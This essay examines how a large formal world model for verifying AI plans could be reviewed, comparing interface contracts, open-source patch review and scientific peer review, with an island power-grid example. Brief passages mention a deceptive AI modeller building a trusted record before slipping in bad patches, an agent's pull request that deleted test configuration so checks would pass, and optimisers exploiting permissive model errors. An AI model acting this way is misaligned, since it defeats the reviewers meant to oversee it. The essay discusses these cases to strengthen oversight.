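where $\dot\varphi$ is the rate at which $\varphi$ changes, $\alpha(a)$ is the push from a disturbance $a$, and $\kappa(\varphi)$ is the pull back towards normal. With no disturbance, $\varphi$ falls to zero. The engineers can check this inequality directly on the equations, without solving them.

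Capucci and Myers prove that such guarantees combine under two conditions. First, what the combined system assumes about its input must not depend on its own output. Second, there must be enough slack. In their version, the pull starts at $\varphi$, and each connection may use up part of it. One connection that uses $0.4\varphi$ leaves $0.6\varphi$. Three such connections would need $1.2\varphi$, so the proof does not apply, although the combined system may still be stable.

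The result is mathematical, and the authors, both funded by ARIA, leave practical implementations to future work. A stability guarantee may also be too weak for some purposes. For example, the grid could always return to normal but deviate enough in the meantime to damage hospital equipment.

### A common language and readable diagrams

To compare two contracts, people must also know that their terms mean the same thing. The epidemiologists may use differential equations, and the household experts a Markov process, in which the next state depends on the present one and on chance. The port's planners may prefer a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. For example, tokens for a waiting ship and a free berth are replaced by a token for a docked ship. A limit of 5% an hour can mean different things in these models. In continuous time, demand could jump by 4% in a minute and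 still be within the limit. A Markov process might guarantee only that the limit holds in 99% of hours. Demand could then exceed the limit in about 88 hours a year, but the grid's proof assumes that it never does.

Dalrymple proposed a "meta-ontology", a framework that would let specialists define their own modelling languages inside it and connect the results. It would not itself list the kinds of things that exist. The April 2024 call for proposals from Dalrymple's programme names many kinds of model that such a framework should express, including Petri nets, differential equations, Markov processes, games with several players and Bayesian networks. Modellers should be able to combine them in three ways: a model can switch between modes, such as normal life and lockdown; two models can run side by side and have to agree wherever they meet; or the output of one model can set the parameters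 of another. According to the call, part of the difficulty is that mathematical modellers work in separate groups that do not know each other's concepts.

In May 2026 this common framework was still a goal. Ammann describes the programme's approach as a bet on diagrams and category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Circuits, Petri nets and many other models consist of objects joined according to rules, so one framework may be able to represent them all.

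Diagrams could also help reviewers. In the lockdown example with the missing quantity, a diagram of the modules would show no line between the epidemic and the households. An epidemiologist might notice this without reading any equations about kettles. Researchers could measure how often experts notice such gaps by showing them correct diagrams with some lines removed.

The Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation, is developing CatColab, a tool built on these ideas. According to the institute's *CatColab*, the aim is for anyone, from citizen to scientist, to be able to describe part of the world in a language they find comfortable, and for the software to combine these descriptions as automatically as possible without sacrificing truth.

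CatColab's current features are more modest. The January release lets users import one model into another as a component. The example in Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) starts with a small diagram in which prey feed predators and predators reduce prey. A user imports it twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, and gets a model of all three. The software can also simulate Petri nets with random events and check whether a net can reach a given state.

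Since June, users have been able to join models in every modelling language CatColab supports by letting the models share variables, according to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026). A new diagram shows how the models are joined, for example that the rabbits belong to both halves of the food chain. Users can also write and simulate systems of polynomial differential equations. The release connects CatColab to AlgebraicJulia, whose packages build and simulate models of this kind in the programming language Julia. So far, only one proof-of-concept analysis uses this connection, and it turns a diagram into a table. The developers plan to use the connection later for models of many interacting individuals and for partial differential equations.

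This still falls well short of what the lockdown example needs. The CatColab releases describe joining Petri nets to Petri nets and stock-flow diagrams to stock-flow diagrams, but the epidemic and the grid may need different kinds of model. Sharing a variable also doesn't check a contract. If both modules share "demand", it will have the same value in each, but someone still has to compare the 15% that one permits with the 5% that the other can tolerate. In January the developers considered CatColab ready for serious conversations with experts about what they need, which seems reasonable given that its published examples have only a few variables.

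### A correct contract that nobody enforced

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft because a program did not follow the written contract for its interface, which was correct. During its nine-month flight, the orbiter regularly fired its thrusters to remove momentum built up in its reaction wheels, the flywheels that controlled which way it pointed. The program, which ran on the ground, calculated the push from each firing and wrote it to a file for the navigation software. The interface document required metric units, newton-seconds, but the program used pound-seconds. The navigators relied on the document and took the figures to be metric.

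One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than they had expected, and the small errors added up. They had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. Later calculations put it at 57 kilometres, below the 80 kilometres that engineers considered the minimum for survival.

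The people involved had defined the module's boundary and written a sound contract for it, but they had not checked the module against that contract. *Lost In Translation* (2009), a NASA case study for its staff, reports that neither the programmers nor the testers used the interface document properly. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had tested the software end to end.

A formal modelling language could prevent this mistake, because it can attach a unit to every quantity, and a program can check that pounds are never connected to newtons. But the program can't detect a wrong label. If a modeller copies a figure in pounds from an old paper and labels it as newtons, the units will match even though the figure is wrong. Only someone who compares the figure with the paper, or with a measurement, will find the error.

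The orbiter's navigators received tracking data throughout the flight, an advantage that auditors of a world model may lack. For months the data did not quite fit the navigators' calculations. They discussed the discrepancies informally but never resolved them.

### Connections that no module contains

If a model of 20 million lines has 10,000 modules of 2,000 lines each, one expert can read any module in ten hours. But $n$ modules form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which for 10,000 modules is almost 50 million. If each module has a declared connection to ten others, a program can check the contracts for the resulting 50,000 connections. Leaving the other pairs unconnected implies that neither module directly affects the other. The lockdown and the household kettles were one of those pairs. If a person spent one minute on each, the work would take about 830 reviewer-years, four times as long as two people's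 first reading of every line.

Modellers can reduce this number by grouping modules. With 100 groups of 100 modules, reviewers compare the groups with each other and the modules within each group, which makes about 500,000 pairs. At a minute each, this takes a little over eight reviewer-years. This works only if the groups' contracts list everything that passes between them. When a reviewer decides that "health" affects "energy" only through hospitals' use of power, she judges 10,000 pairs of modules at once, and she may overlook other links, such as the power used by kettles.

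Checking every pair of modules can still miss a conflict. Suppose the grid module assumes that 8 of the island's 20 emergency workers will be available to it after a storm, while the port module assumes 7 and the epidemic module 9. Any two modules together need at most 17 workers, so every pair of contracts is compatible, but all three need 24. To expose the conflict, somebody has to recognize that emergency workers are a shared resource and give them a module of their own.

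Some things also appear in several modules at different levels of detail. A hospital is a consumer of power in the grid module, a number of beds in the epidemic module and an employer in a model of the economy. If the household module adds up to a peak of 75 while the grid module has an island-wide limit of 60, a program can find the contradiction, but only after someone has specified that the two figures describe the same demand. Dalrymple's programme aims for a language that can express such relations, for instance that one model is a coarser version of another. Capucci and Myers also prove that a certificate for a simpler system carries over to a detailed one if the simpler system correctly simulates it, which is the idea behind over-approximation, but someone must first prove that the simulation is correct.

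Feedback can make a combination of modules unstable even when each module is harmless alone. Suppose the island's operator sets tomorrow's price from today's demand, adding 1.2 cents to the normal price for every megawatt-hour above normal demand and subtracting 1.2 cents for every megawatt-hour below. Islanders use 0.9 megawatt-hours less than normal for every cent the price is above normal, and 0.9 more for every cent below. An extra megawatt-hour today then leads to a shortfall of 1.08 tomorrow and an excess of about 1.17 the day after. The swings grow by 8% a day and double in about nine days. An economist who reviews the pricing rule and a sociologist who reviews the islanders' behaviour will each find a modest, sensible response. The instability depends on the product of 1.2 and 0.9, and neither reviewer has both numbers. A contract check can catch it only if the contracts limit how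 strongly each module responds and somebody checks whether the whole loop is stable.

### Who reviews the whole

The case study on the orbiter quotes Tom Gavin of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who blamed "the failure of us to look at it end-to-end" rather than the original error. SpaceNews reported that the causes listed by the investigators included inadequate consideration of the mission as a total system. A second spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, was already on its way, and the investigators recommended auditing all data that passed between the two organisations running that mission and appointing one overall manager. The navigators corrected the units and the lander reached Mars on the right course, but it crashed because of an unrelated software problem during its descent.

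A world model would need people with the same responsibility for the whole. If contracts average 20 lines, 10,000 of them come to 200,000 lines. On the earlier assumptions, one person could read them all in 1,000 hours, or a year of review work. This reader would not need to understand how each module works, but she would need to know enough about many fields to suspect a missing connection. People with that breadth may be even scarcer than specialists. Pairs of experts from neighbouring fields could do part of the work by listing what might cross the boundary between their fields. They should make the list before reading the contracts, because reading them first would make the experts more likely to think only of what was already there.

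Reviewers of the whole also need to run the combined model. They could simulate a past lockdown and compare the result with the meter readings. In the example with the missing quantity, simulated demand would hardly change while recorded demand jumped, so the reviewers would know that a connection was missing even if nobody had thought of it. They can only run this check on recorded events, which rules out a catastrophe that has never happened.

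## Reviewing every change, as open-source projects do

Modules give each expert something short enough to read, but AI agents would keep changing the modules after she had read them. davidad's plan therefore has people review each proposed change to the model, called a patch, before it enters the official version. Open-source software projects have worked this way for decades, and researchers have studied what the method catches and misses.

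### One patch from submission to merge

Suppose an AI modeller studies the island's vehicle register and concludes that all 2,000 households may soon own an electric car with a 7.5-kilowatt charger. If every car charges at once, they use 15 megawatt-hours in an hour. The modeller submits a patch that divides demand into household use $h_t$, still at most 60, and car charging $c_t$, at most 15:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + w_t + g_t - h_t - c_t$$

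In a workflow diagram in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, separately trained copies of an AI model write patches to the world model from conversations with scientists, scientific papers and data. Another copy turns people's deliberations about risks and benefits into patches to the safety specification. All the patches go into one version-control system, which keeps every version and records who changed what. People audit and review every patch there before the search for a safety proof begins.

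Software checks the patch first. In February 2025, Dalrymple's programme offered £14.2 million for teams to build the version-control system and its user interfaces. In its call for proposals, the programme asked for automatic checking of types and proofs. A type check confirms, for example, that car charging is an amount of energy and that every module that used the old demand figure still receives a suitable quantity. A proof check then tests the controller's safety proof against the new equation. Here the proof fails. The programme also asked for software that produces a counterexample in such cases, which here would be the windless evening when demand reaches 75.

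Here the patch is right, and the proof fails because the island is less safe than people thought. In the design that Ammann published in 2026, the database can reject a change unless it comes with the required proofs. If those included a proof of the controller's safety, the database would reject the correct information about the cars and keep the false limit. It would be better to require proof only that the new model is consistent, accept the patch if people judge it true, and withdraw the controller's certificate until someone repairs the controller.

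A power engineer reviewing the patch approves the charger's rating but defers to a transport planner on the number of cars. Another reviewer objects that some cars can feed electricity back into the grid. The system records the approval, the deferral and the objection. The 2025 call also asks for detailed permissions, which could limit who may approve changes to each module, and for cryptography that protects the records from tampering.

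Meanwhile, another agent has proposed supplying ships in the port with up to 10 megawatts. The island's main transformer can carry 80. The cars alone would raise maximum demand from 60 to 75 and the ships alone would raise it to 70, but together they would raise it to 85. Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, compares lines of text, so it would merge both patches without reporting a conflict if they changed different lines. Ammann's design merges structured objects, such as quantities and the relations between them. When two patches conflict, it reports the constraint that they violate together. Here that is the transformer's limit, which it can report only if somebody has put the transformer in the model.

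Finally, people have to update specifications written for the old version. Kolly and Segerie compare this to Git's "rebase" command, which reapplies someone's changes on top of a newer version. Suppose a specification requires supply to cover at least 90% of demand in every hour. After the patch, "demand" is no longer a single quantity. The island must be able to supply 67.5 in the worst hour if the word now includes cars, but only 54 if it means households alone. Software can find every specification that used the old word, but the islanders or their representatives have to decide which meaning they want.

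### Patches small enough to understand

The annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation suggests two mathematical tools for keeping each patch within one expert's understanding. One is double-pushout rewriting, which defines a patch by three pieces of a model:

$$L \leftarrow K \rightarrow R$$

$L$ is the piece the patch applies to, $K$ is the part of it that stays, and $R$ is the result. The patch for the cars applies to the battery and the old demand figure. It keeps the battery, deletes the old demand figure, and attaches two new quantities to the battery. The method forbids any deletion that would leave a connection with nothing at one end. If the port module also used the old demand figure, the modeller would have to include that connection in the patch and specify what replaces it, so the reviewer can see every direct connection that the patch breaks. The other tool, δ-lenses, carries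 a change from one description of a system to another, for example from an hourly model of the grid to a coarser yearly one.

Some programmers follow a similar discipline without the mathematics. Eric Raymond, an open-source advocate, led the technical work on NTPsec, a program that synchronises computer clocks. In NTPsec's *Single head, provable steps* (2017), he recommends small changes. Before each change, the programmer works out its invariants, the properties it must preserve, and then checks at every step that they still hold. Done well, the work resembles a proof whose steps are simple enough to verify in one's head, though Raymond adds that nobody always does it well.

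*The software industry* (apenwarr, 2026) mentions other teams that limit each change to about 500 lines, so a 6,000-line feature becomes twelve patches. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read one patch in two and a half hours. The agents in the earlier example change 200,000 lines a day, so they would submit 400 patches of this size daily.

A short patch can require a lot of knowledge to review. *Incremental Change*, an essay on engineering practice, argues that a small change can't safely skip the checks engineers apply to a whole design, though many people believe it can. Changing a single number, the island's demand limit, invalidated the safety proof.

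*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often reviewers refer to something outside the patch they are reviewing. In 92,042 comments on changes by AI agents, at least 6.5% named an existing part of the software that the change did not touch. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many references. The odds of such a reference rose by about 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, and the pattern was similar for changes by people. Most of the increase seems to occur between small and medium-sized projects, so it may not continue to the scale of a world model. Still, an expert who reads only the patch is likely to miss things that matter. Interface contracts help by listing what other modules rely on, but someone also has to read the twelve small patches together and check whether the whole feature makes sense.

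### What reviewers find in open-source software

Raymond also made the best-known claim for open review, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* in the late 1990s. He relied on users as much as readers. He argued that if enough people test a program and work on it, almost every problem will come up for somebody, and the solution will be obvious to somebody else.

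Review by reading alone finds fewer defects than programmers expect. In 2013, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft by observing and surveying developers and classifying 570 of their review comments. Developers and managers said their main reason for review was to find defects, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect, and most of those were small mistakes in logic. Comments most often suggested improvements to the code, such as making it more readable. The developers' main difficulty was understanding the change and its context. Review also had benefits they had not emphasised, such as spreading knowledge of the code through the team. This would be useful for a world model too, since davidad's plan requires people to understand the model collectively.

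Careful review seems to reduce defects. In 2014, Shane McIntosh and colleagues compared components of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They distinguished coverage, the share of changes that anyone had reviewed, from participation, measured by signs such as whether reviewers discussed a change or approved it implausibly fast. In their statistical models, components with low coverage had up to two additional defects after release, and those with low participation had up to five. Some components with high coverage still had many defects. These are correlations, but they suggest that approval of every patch is weak evidence that the code has few defects.

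Reviewers' expertise also matters. According to Farrag, Thongtanunam and colleagues found in 2016 that modules had more defects after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. A world model needs more kinds of expertise than most programs do, so reviewers' lack of expertise may be a greater problem there.

The Heartbleed flaw shows how long an error can remain in code that anyone can read. It was in OpenSSL, which encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites. At the end of 2011, a contributor added a feature that let one computer check that another was still connected by sending a short message for it to return. The sender also stated the message's length, but the program did not check it. An attacker could send a few letters, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive other data from the server's memory, sometimes including passwords.

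One reviewer read the patch and approved it. The flaw stayed in released versions for two years, until researchers at Google and the security company Codenomicon found it independently in 2014. Anyone could have read the code, but OpenSSL had only one full-time developer, and most organisations that used it assumed that others were checking it. The error was also an omission, so the reviewer had to notice that a line of code was missing, just as a reader of the island model had to notice that it lacked power lines.

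In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. Someone using a false identity had contributed useful work for about two years and won the trust of the volunteer running the project, who then shared control of it. The engineer noticed the attack only because logging in had become slightly slower.

A world model project could make such an attack harder by requiring approvals from two people who work for different organisations, and by letting no one approve their own patches. It should apply the same caution to AI modellers. Reviewers should read a modeller's patches carefully even after a thousand good ones, when they will be tempted to read quickly, because a deceptive system would have built up the same record.

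### When AI agents write the patches

AI would write most of the patches in the proposed system, unlike in traditional open source. This has now happened in ordinary software, so there is evidence about how reviewers cope.

GitHub, the main website for open-source projects, calls a patch submitted for review a pull request. AIDev, a dataset many researchers use, contains 932,791 pull requests written by five AI agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes its most studied part, 33,596 requests from 2,807 fairly popular projects. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) reports that one of the agents, OpenAI's Codex, opened more than 400,000 requests in two months. By June 2026, agents were opening over 17 million a month, about 18 times the number in AIDev, according to GitHub figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and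 Baltes, 2026).

Maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, accept many of these changes. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 567 requests written with Claude Code and found that maintainers had merged 83.8% of them, more than half without further changes. But acceptance rates depend heavily on which requests researchers count. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives a rate of 45% for GitHub's Copilot agent, while *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives 68%. The 68% figure includes only closed requests that someone other than the creator had commented on. Maintainers also accept changes to documentation more readily than changes to what a program does.

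An accepted change may have had no reviewer. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests in the most studied part of AIDev, and a human reviewer for only 16%. The developer who started the agent may have read its work before submitting it, but GitHub would not record that.

In projects with changes from both AI agents and people, humans reviewed only about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing test, compared with less than 2% on people's. Counting every such comment as a review in a world model's database would overstate how much people had examined.

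Projects seem to be becoming more careful. In May 2025, 34% of the projects that received agents' requests merged all of them without review, but by February 2026 only 13% did, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Projects that skipped some reviews skipped them far more often for tests (69%) than for bug fixes (25%). This is risky because a faulty test can let many faulty changes through. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, describe a request that removed the configuration of a project's automatic checks so that the software would pass. A world model project should therefore give patches to its checks and contracts the strictest review.

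Reviewers' time has become the main shortage. Treude and Baltes cite an analysis of 22,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells such analytics. From the period when the developers' organisations used AI least to the period when they used it most, median review time per change rose more than fivefold, and merges without any review rose by 31%. Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily help. Xu, Medappa and Tunc studied projects that adopted one in 2025 in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Reviews of people's changes became more efficient, but the projects received so many more submissions that the maintainers' workload grew.

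Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular projects for requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-written work. They found 1,786 in only 76 projects, with the monthly number rising from 50 in October 2025 to 335 in July 2026. Maintainers merged fewer than 1% and usually closed the rest within hours, often without giving a reason. Most projects have no such label, so the true number is surely higher. Reviewing is difficult partly because reviewers can no longer infer from a long, tidy patch alone that its author worked hard and understood the code, as *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out.

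Some large projects have responded with rules, which Treude and Baltes collected:

| Project | Rule |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Contributors label changes that they made with AI tools. |
| LLVM, a set of compiler tools | Contributors add the same label, and no agent may act in the project's spaces without human approval. |
| Rust, a programming language | Contributors must disclose AI-written changes and arrange them in advance. The changes must be noncritical, well tested and well reviewed. |
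| Ghostty, a terminal program | Software closes requests from anyone for whom no maintainer has vouched. |
| Ladybird, a web browser | Only maintainers may change the code. |
| OpenAI's Codex | Outsiders may not contribute code. |

A world model project would run its own agents, so it could avoid a flood of patches from strangers. But it could not adopt Rust's rule of reserving critical parts for people, because it would need AI systems to write those parts.

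Ammann's design would also keep a record of how agents reached each change, including failed attempts. Several companies already sell something similar for software. A reviewer could use the record to see where the figure of 15 came from, though a long one would give her more to read. Treude and Baltes reviewed 22 documents containing complaints about the loss of this information, but none of the documents included a test of whether having it helps reviewers find defects.

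Contrary to davidad's view, *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now achieve every stated goal of code review faster than people can. It makes exceptions for security-critical parts of regulated systems, design decisions with lasting consequences, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements no agent can access. Those exceptions cover much of a world model. Agents might take over reviewing formatting or generated tables, but by the paper's own argument, people would still be responsible for deciding whether the demand limit is right.

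### From approved patches to a sound model

Suppose reviewers have approved every patch. It is tempting to conclude that the model is sound, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen on the island. The reasoning would go like this. Let $M_0$ be the first version and $M_n$ the version after $n$ patches, and let $S(M)$ mean that model $M$ is sound. Then

$$S(M_0) \;\wedge\; \big[S(M_{k-1}) \Rightarrow S(M_k) \text{ for every } k \le n\big] \;\Rightarrow\; S(M_n)$$

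If the first version of the model is sound and every patch preserves soundness, the latest version is sound. But a reviewer's approval shows only that she found the patch reasonable, given what she knew of the model at the time, which doesn't establish that the patch preserves soundness.

The condition is easy to establish for some patches. A patch that only allows more behaviour, such as a higher limit on demand, can't make a sound model unsound. A program can often identify the patches that rule something out, so reviewers could spend most of their time on those.

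Even then, a series of reasonable patches can add up to a bad model. In the island example, before the electric cars, the battery lost 10 megawatt-hours in the worst hour and still held 10 after three hours. Over several years, islanders open ten businesses, including a bakery and a cold store, each of which uses up to 0.9 megawatt-hours an hour. Each time, an agent proposes leaving the new business out of the model because its use is negligible next to a demand of 60, and the reviewer agrees. Together the ten businesses use up to 9, so the battery now loses 19 in the worst hour and runs empty early in the third.

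Modellers can prevent this failure with an error budget. A battery holding 40 can lose at most 13.3 an hour for three hours, so the model can leave out at most 3.3 in total. If modellers must state how much each such patch leaves out, a program can track the total. The first three businesses would use 2.7 of the budget, and the program would reject the fourth omission. But this works only for simplifications that people can measure in a common unit, and only if they know they are simplifying.

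Software projects have no general solution to gradual decay either. Reviewers sometimes notice it, and Farrag cites a study of OpenStack in which they pointed out symptoms such as duplicated functions. But in another study Farrag cites, when a change significantly altered how a program's modules fit together, developers discussed the effect on the overall design only about a third of the time.

ezyang, in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, proposes to change what review is for. The author, who works on the machine-learning software PyTorch, wants authors to fix mechanical faults with AI before anyone else reads the patch. Reviewers would then use their time to agree on the rules that hold throughout the system and to keep a shared picture of what it should do. In a world model, such a rule might be that no module may omit a load without charging it to the error budget.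 A reviewer who knows the rule can apply it to a patch in any module.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to test whether people have such a picture. It reports that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code while people write fewer review comments per line. Under the proposal, independent auditors would select a piece of work, which may consist of hundreds of changes, and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people would not be allowed to use AI during the examination. If they could not explain the work, its development would stop until they could. The proposal concerns AI research, and nobody has yet shown that it prevents errors, but it would suit a world model well. An auditor could ask the grid team what happens to the battery after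 three windless hours, which a list of approvals would not show.

Over time, there may also be nobody left who knows the old parts of a model well. The database may show that two experts approved the port module, although one has since retired and the other remembers little of it. Patch review doesn't prompt anyone to reread the module until someone changes it. The project could let approvals expire, so that old parts have to be reviewed again. Having two people reread every line of a 20-million-line model once every five years, at 200 lines an hour, would take 40 full-time reviewers. That is far fewer than the 730 needed to keep up with new patches, but reviewers might often put off rereading to do more urgent work.

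The reasoning above also assumes that the island stays the same. When electric cars made the original demand limit false, nobody had changed the model, so there was no patch to review. Modellers can attach a condition to such a claim, for instance that it holds while the island has fewer than 100 electric cars, and have a program check that number against the vehicle register every month. They can do this only for changes they foresee. For the rest, they depend on monitoring and on experts who reread old modules to check that they still fit the island.

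### Errors that no user reports

Open-source projects rely on their users as well as on review to find faults. When the Linux kernel crashes, some of its many users report it. A user found even the xz backdoor, after noticing the small delay it caused.

Nobody runs a world model in that sense. Without a monitor, the island's operator would have learned of the wrong demand limit only from the blackout. A mistake in a world model can go unnoticed in the same way as Heartbleed, which did not crash the servers it exposed. Software defect counts, such as McIntosh and colleagues', also depend largely on what people discover after release, so a world model project would have no comparable figure for judging how well its reviewers were doing.

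The reports that do arrive will be one-sided. If the model wrongly forbids a safe plan, the operator loses money and complains, and somebody writes a patch. But an operator whose dangerous plan is wrongly permitted gets her certificate and has no reason to object. Suppose a model contains 100 errors of each kind, and people fix 80 of the errors that make it too strict in response to complaints. The model then has 20 of those left, along with all 100 that make it too permissive. Each correction may be sound, but reviewers will learn almost nothing from the operators' experience about the errors that can cause harm.

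Searching through many plans for the cheapest one that passes makes this worse. An AI system that does this will tend to find plans that exploit permissive errors, because ignoring a real danger is often cheaper than guarding against it. If the model leaves out ten businesses, the cheapest plan that passes will keep too little energy in the battery.

The project therefore has to create the missing reports itself. It could pay people to find dangerous plans that the model permits, as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. It could also require an explanation whenever a new plan is much cheaper than any earlier one. On the island, an engineer who asked why the controller suddenly needed so little reserve might discover the bakery and the cold store before the first windless evening.

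## Checking the science, as peer reviewers do

A code reviewer can check a program against what its authors wanted it to do, but a domain expert reviewing a world model has to check it against the world. If an AI modeller assumes that the island's wind turbines never freeze and encodes that assumption without error, the module does what its author intended but is still wrong.

Scientists have long reviewed one another's claims about the world, so their experience is the closest guide to how well experts could do this.

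### What an expert checks

Take the module for the island's wind farm. Its central law gives the power of one turbine:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,A\,C\,v^3$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air, $A$ the area the blades sweep, $C$ the share of the wind's energy the turbine captures, and $v$ the wind speed.

The reviewer first checks where each part came from. The cube comes from basic physics, because the energy in each kilogram of air grows with the square of its speed, and faster wind also brings more air through the blades. The value of $C$ comes from tests, perhaps on a new turbine with clean blades. An AI modeller may have copied the value from a paper that copied it from another, so the reviewer follows the references back to a measurement.

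She then checks the range of wind speeds over which the law is valid. On a typical turbine, the controls hold the power steady once the wind passes about 12 metres per second, and stop the blades at about 25 to prevent damage. A module that applied the cube law at every speed would predict the most electricity during storms that shut the farm down.

Some parameter values deserve more of the reviewer's time than others. If the modeller overestimates the wind speed by 10%, the predicted power is about 33% too high, because power scales with the cube of wind speed and $1.1^3$ is about 1.33. The same error in air density raises it by only 10%. So she would want to know whether anyone measured the wind at blade height or just took readings from the airfield.

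Each turbine also slows the wind for those behind it, and engineers have several rival formulas for this effect. Under davidad's rule, a plan must pass under the least favourable theory, but this protects the island only if the modeller has included that theory. The reviewer therefore needs to know which theories her colleagues take seriously.

She can look for omitted causes by working backwards from the harm. She lists everything that could stop the whole wind farm on a cold evening, then checks whether each item is in the module. Her list would include ice on the blades and a rule that stops the turbines while birds migrate.

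Finally, she checks the stated uncertainty. If the module gives the average output to within 5%, she asks what that range covers. A range calculated from one year of readings may leave out the difference between a windy year and a calm one.

Whether an error matters depends on how people will use the module. A 5% error may be harmless in a yearly fuel budget but invalidate a proof about one evening. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* therefore requires validation for the intended use before anyone trusts a system that depends on the model. The paper is about models learned from data, but the rule applies equally well to formal ones. The paper also warns that an error in a reused model spreads to every system trained in it and every certification based on it. Reviewers should therefore state the use for which they approve a module. If engineers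 later move the wind module from the fuel budget to a safety proof, somebody has to review it again.

### Testing the reviewers

Nobody knows how many errors ordinary papers contain, so Godlee and colleagues in 1998, and Schroter and colleagues in 2008, planted errors in papers to see how many of them reviewers would find. Schroter and colleagues also trained reviewers, but the training had only a small effect. A world model project should therefore not assume that training its auditors will make up for a low detection rate.

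The project could run the same experiment on its own auditors. If it plants 20 errors in copies of several modules and the auditors find 12, their detection rate is 60%, though with so few errors the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The average may also hide the most important result, such as that the auditors found all ten wrong numbers but only two of the ten omissions. Testers can plant an omission by deleting something true from a good module, such as the ice on the blades.

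Planted errors are limited to those somebody thought of, and auditors may do worse on errors that nobody on the project has imagined. Auditors may also read more carefully if they know they are being tested, so the testers should mix the altered copies with ordinary work. They should also make sure that no altered copy enters the official model.

Journal referees are an imperfect comparison for the project's auditors. Referees usually volunteer and read a finished paper, whereas the project could pay its auditors, give them several days and let them run the module. On the other hand, a referee is seldom the last safeguard before someone relies on the result.

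In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran another kind of test, a consistency experiment, which had separate groups judge the same papers and compared their decisions. The results of such experiments are easy to misread, because reviewers often agree by chance. Two committees that each accept a quarter of papers at random will agree on 62.5% of them. Two auditors who each approve 90% of modules at random, without reading any, will agree on 82%.

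Conference reviewers also judge whether a paper is interesting, and sensible people differ on that. Auditors only have to decide whether a module is true enough for its purpose, so they should agree more often. But they may agree because they learned from the same textbook and share blind spots.

If AI agents wrote modules, auditors would have more to check, and an agent can attach a polished scientific justification to every module it proposes. Auditors may catch a smaller share of errors when they receive a hundred modules a month than when they receive ten, so the project would have to keep planting errors to measure the detection rate as the workload grows.

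### A proof that no referee read whole

Referees have also faced a proof too long for any of them to read. Mathematicians describe symmetry with groups, collections of transformations such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles. The usual estimate of its length is 15,000 pages, though Scientific American reported that some put it closer to 10,000.

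Each article in the proof of the classification of finite simple groups could have its own referees, but nobody refereed the whole proof. Solomon recalls in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that some articles cited others that never appeared in print. The group theorist Michael Aschbacher adds, in a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, that the proof relied on "well-known" results whose proofs were sometimes not in the literature.

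The largest gap concerned a class called the quasithin groups. Around 1980 Geoff Mason announced that he had classified them, but he never published the work. He slowly distributed a long manuscript to a few colleagues, section by section, and it took years for anyone to realise it was incomplete. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the project, declared the classification finished. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof. By then group theorists had been relying on the theorem for more than twenty years and had used it to settle nearly every major problem in their field.

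davidad's version-control system might catch this kind of failure. Everyone deferred to an expert whose work did not exist in a form that others could check. If reviewers had been required to record each deferral, a search would have shown that many approvals rested on one unpublished manuscript.

Trust also affects how people read what does exist. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky became alarmed about this after an error went unnoticed in a complicated paper. In Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used To Be*, he observed that readers hardly ever check a trusted author's technical argument in detail when it resembles correct ones. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat the classification as a good case for historians studying the role of trust and consensus in mathematics.

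Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had begun in 1982 to write out a complete new proof in one place. By 2018 they and their colleagues had published seven of a planned twelve volumes. This second version needed corrections too. The 2022 edition of the errata list kept by Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues credits 18 readers by name for finding errors, and its first corrections are to two references that pointed to the wrong books. Aschbacher (2005), in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, thinks nobody can write out a very long and complicated argument without error.

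### What the computer-checked version found

Axiom published its Lean version of the proof in October 2026. Most of the problems it found in the published proof were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. Thirty-four were noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages. These remained after specialists had refereed the articles, used them for decades and rewritten large parts of them.

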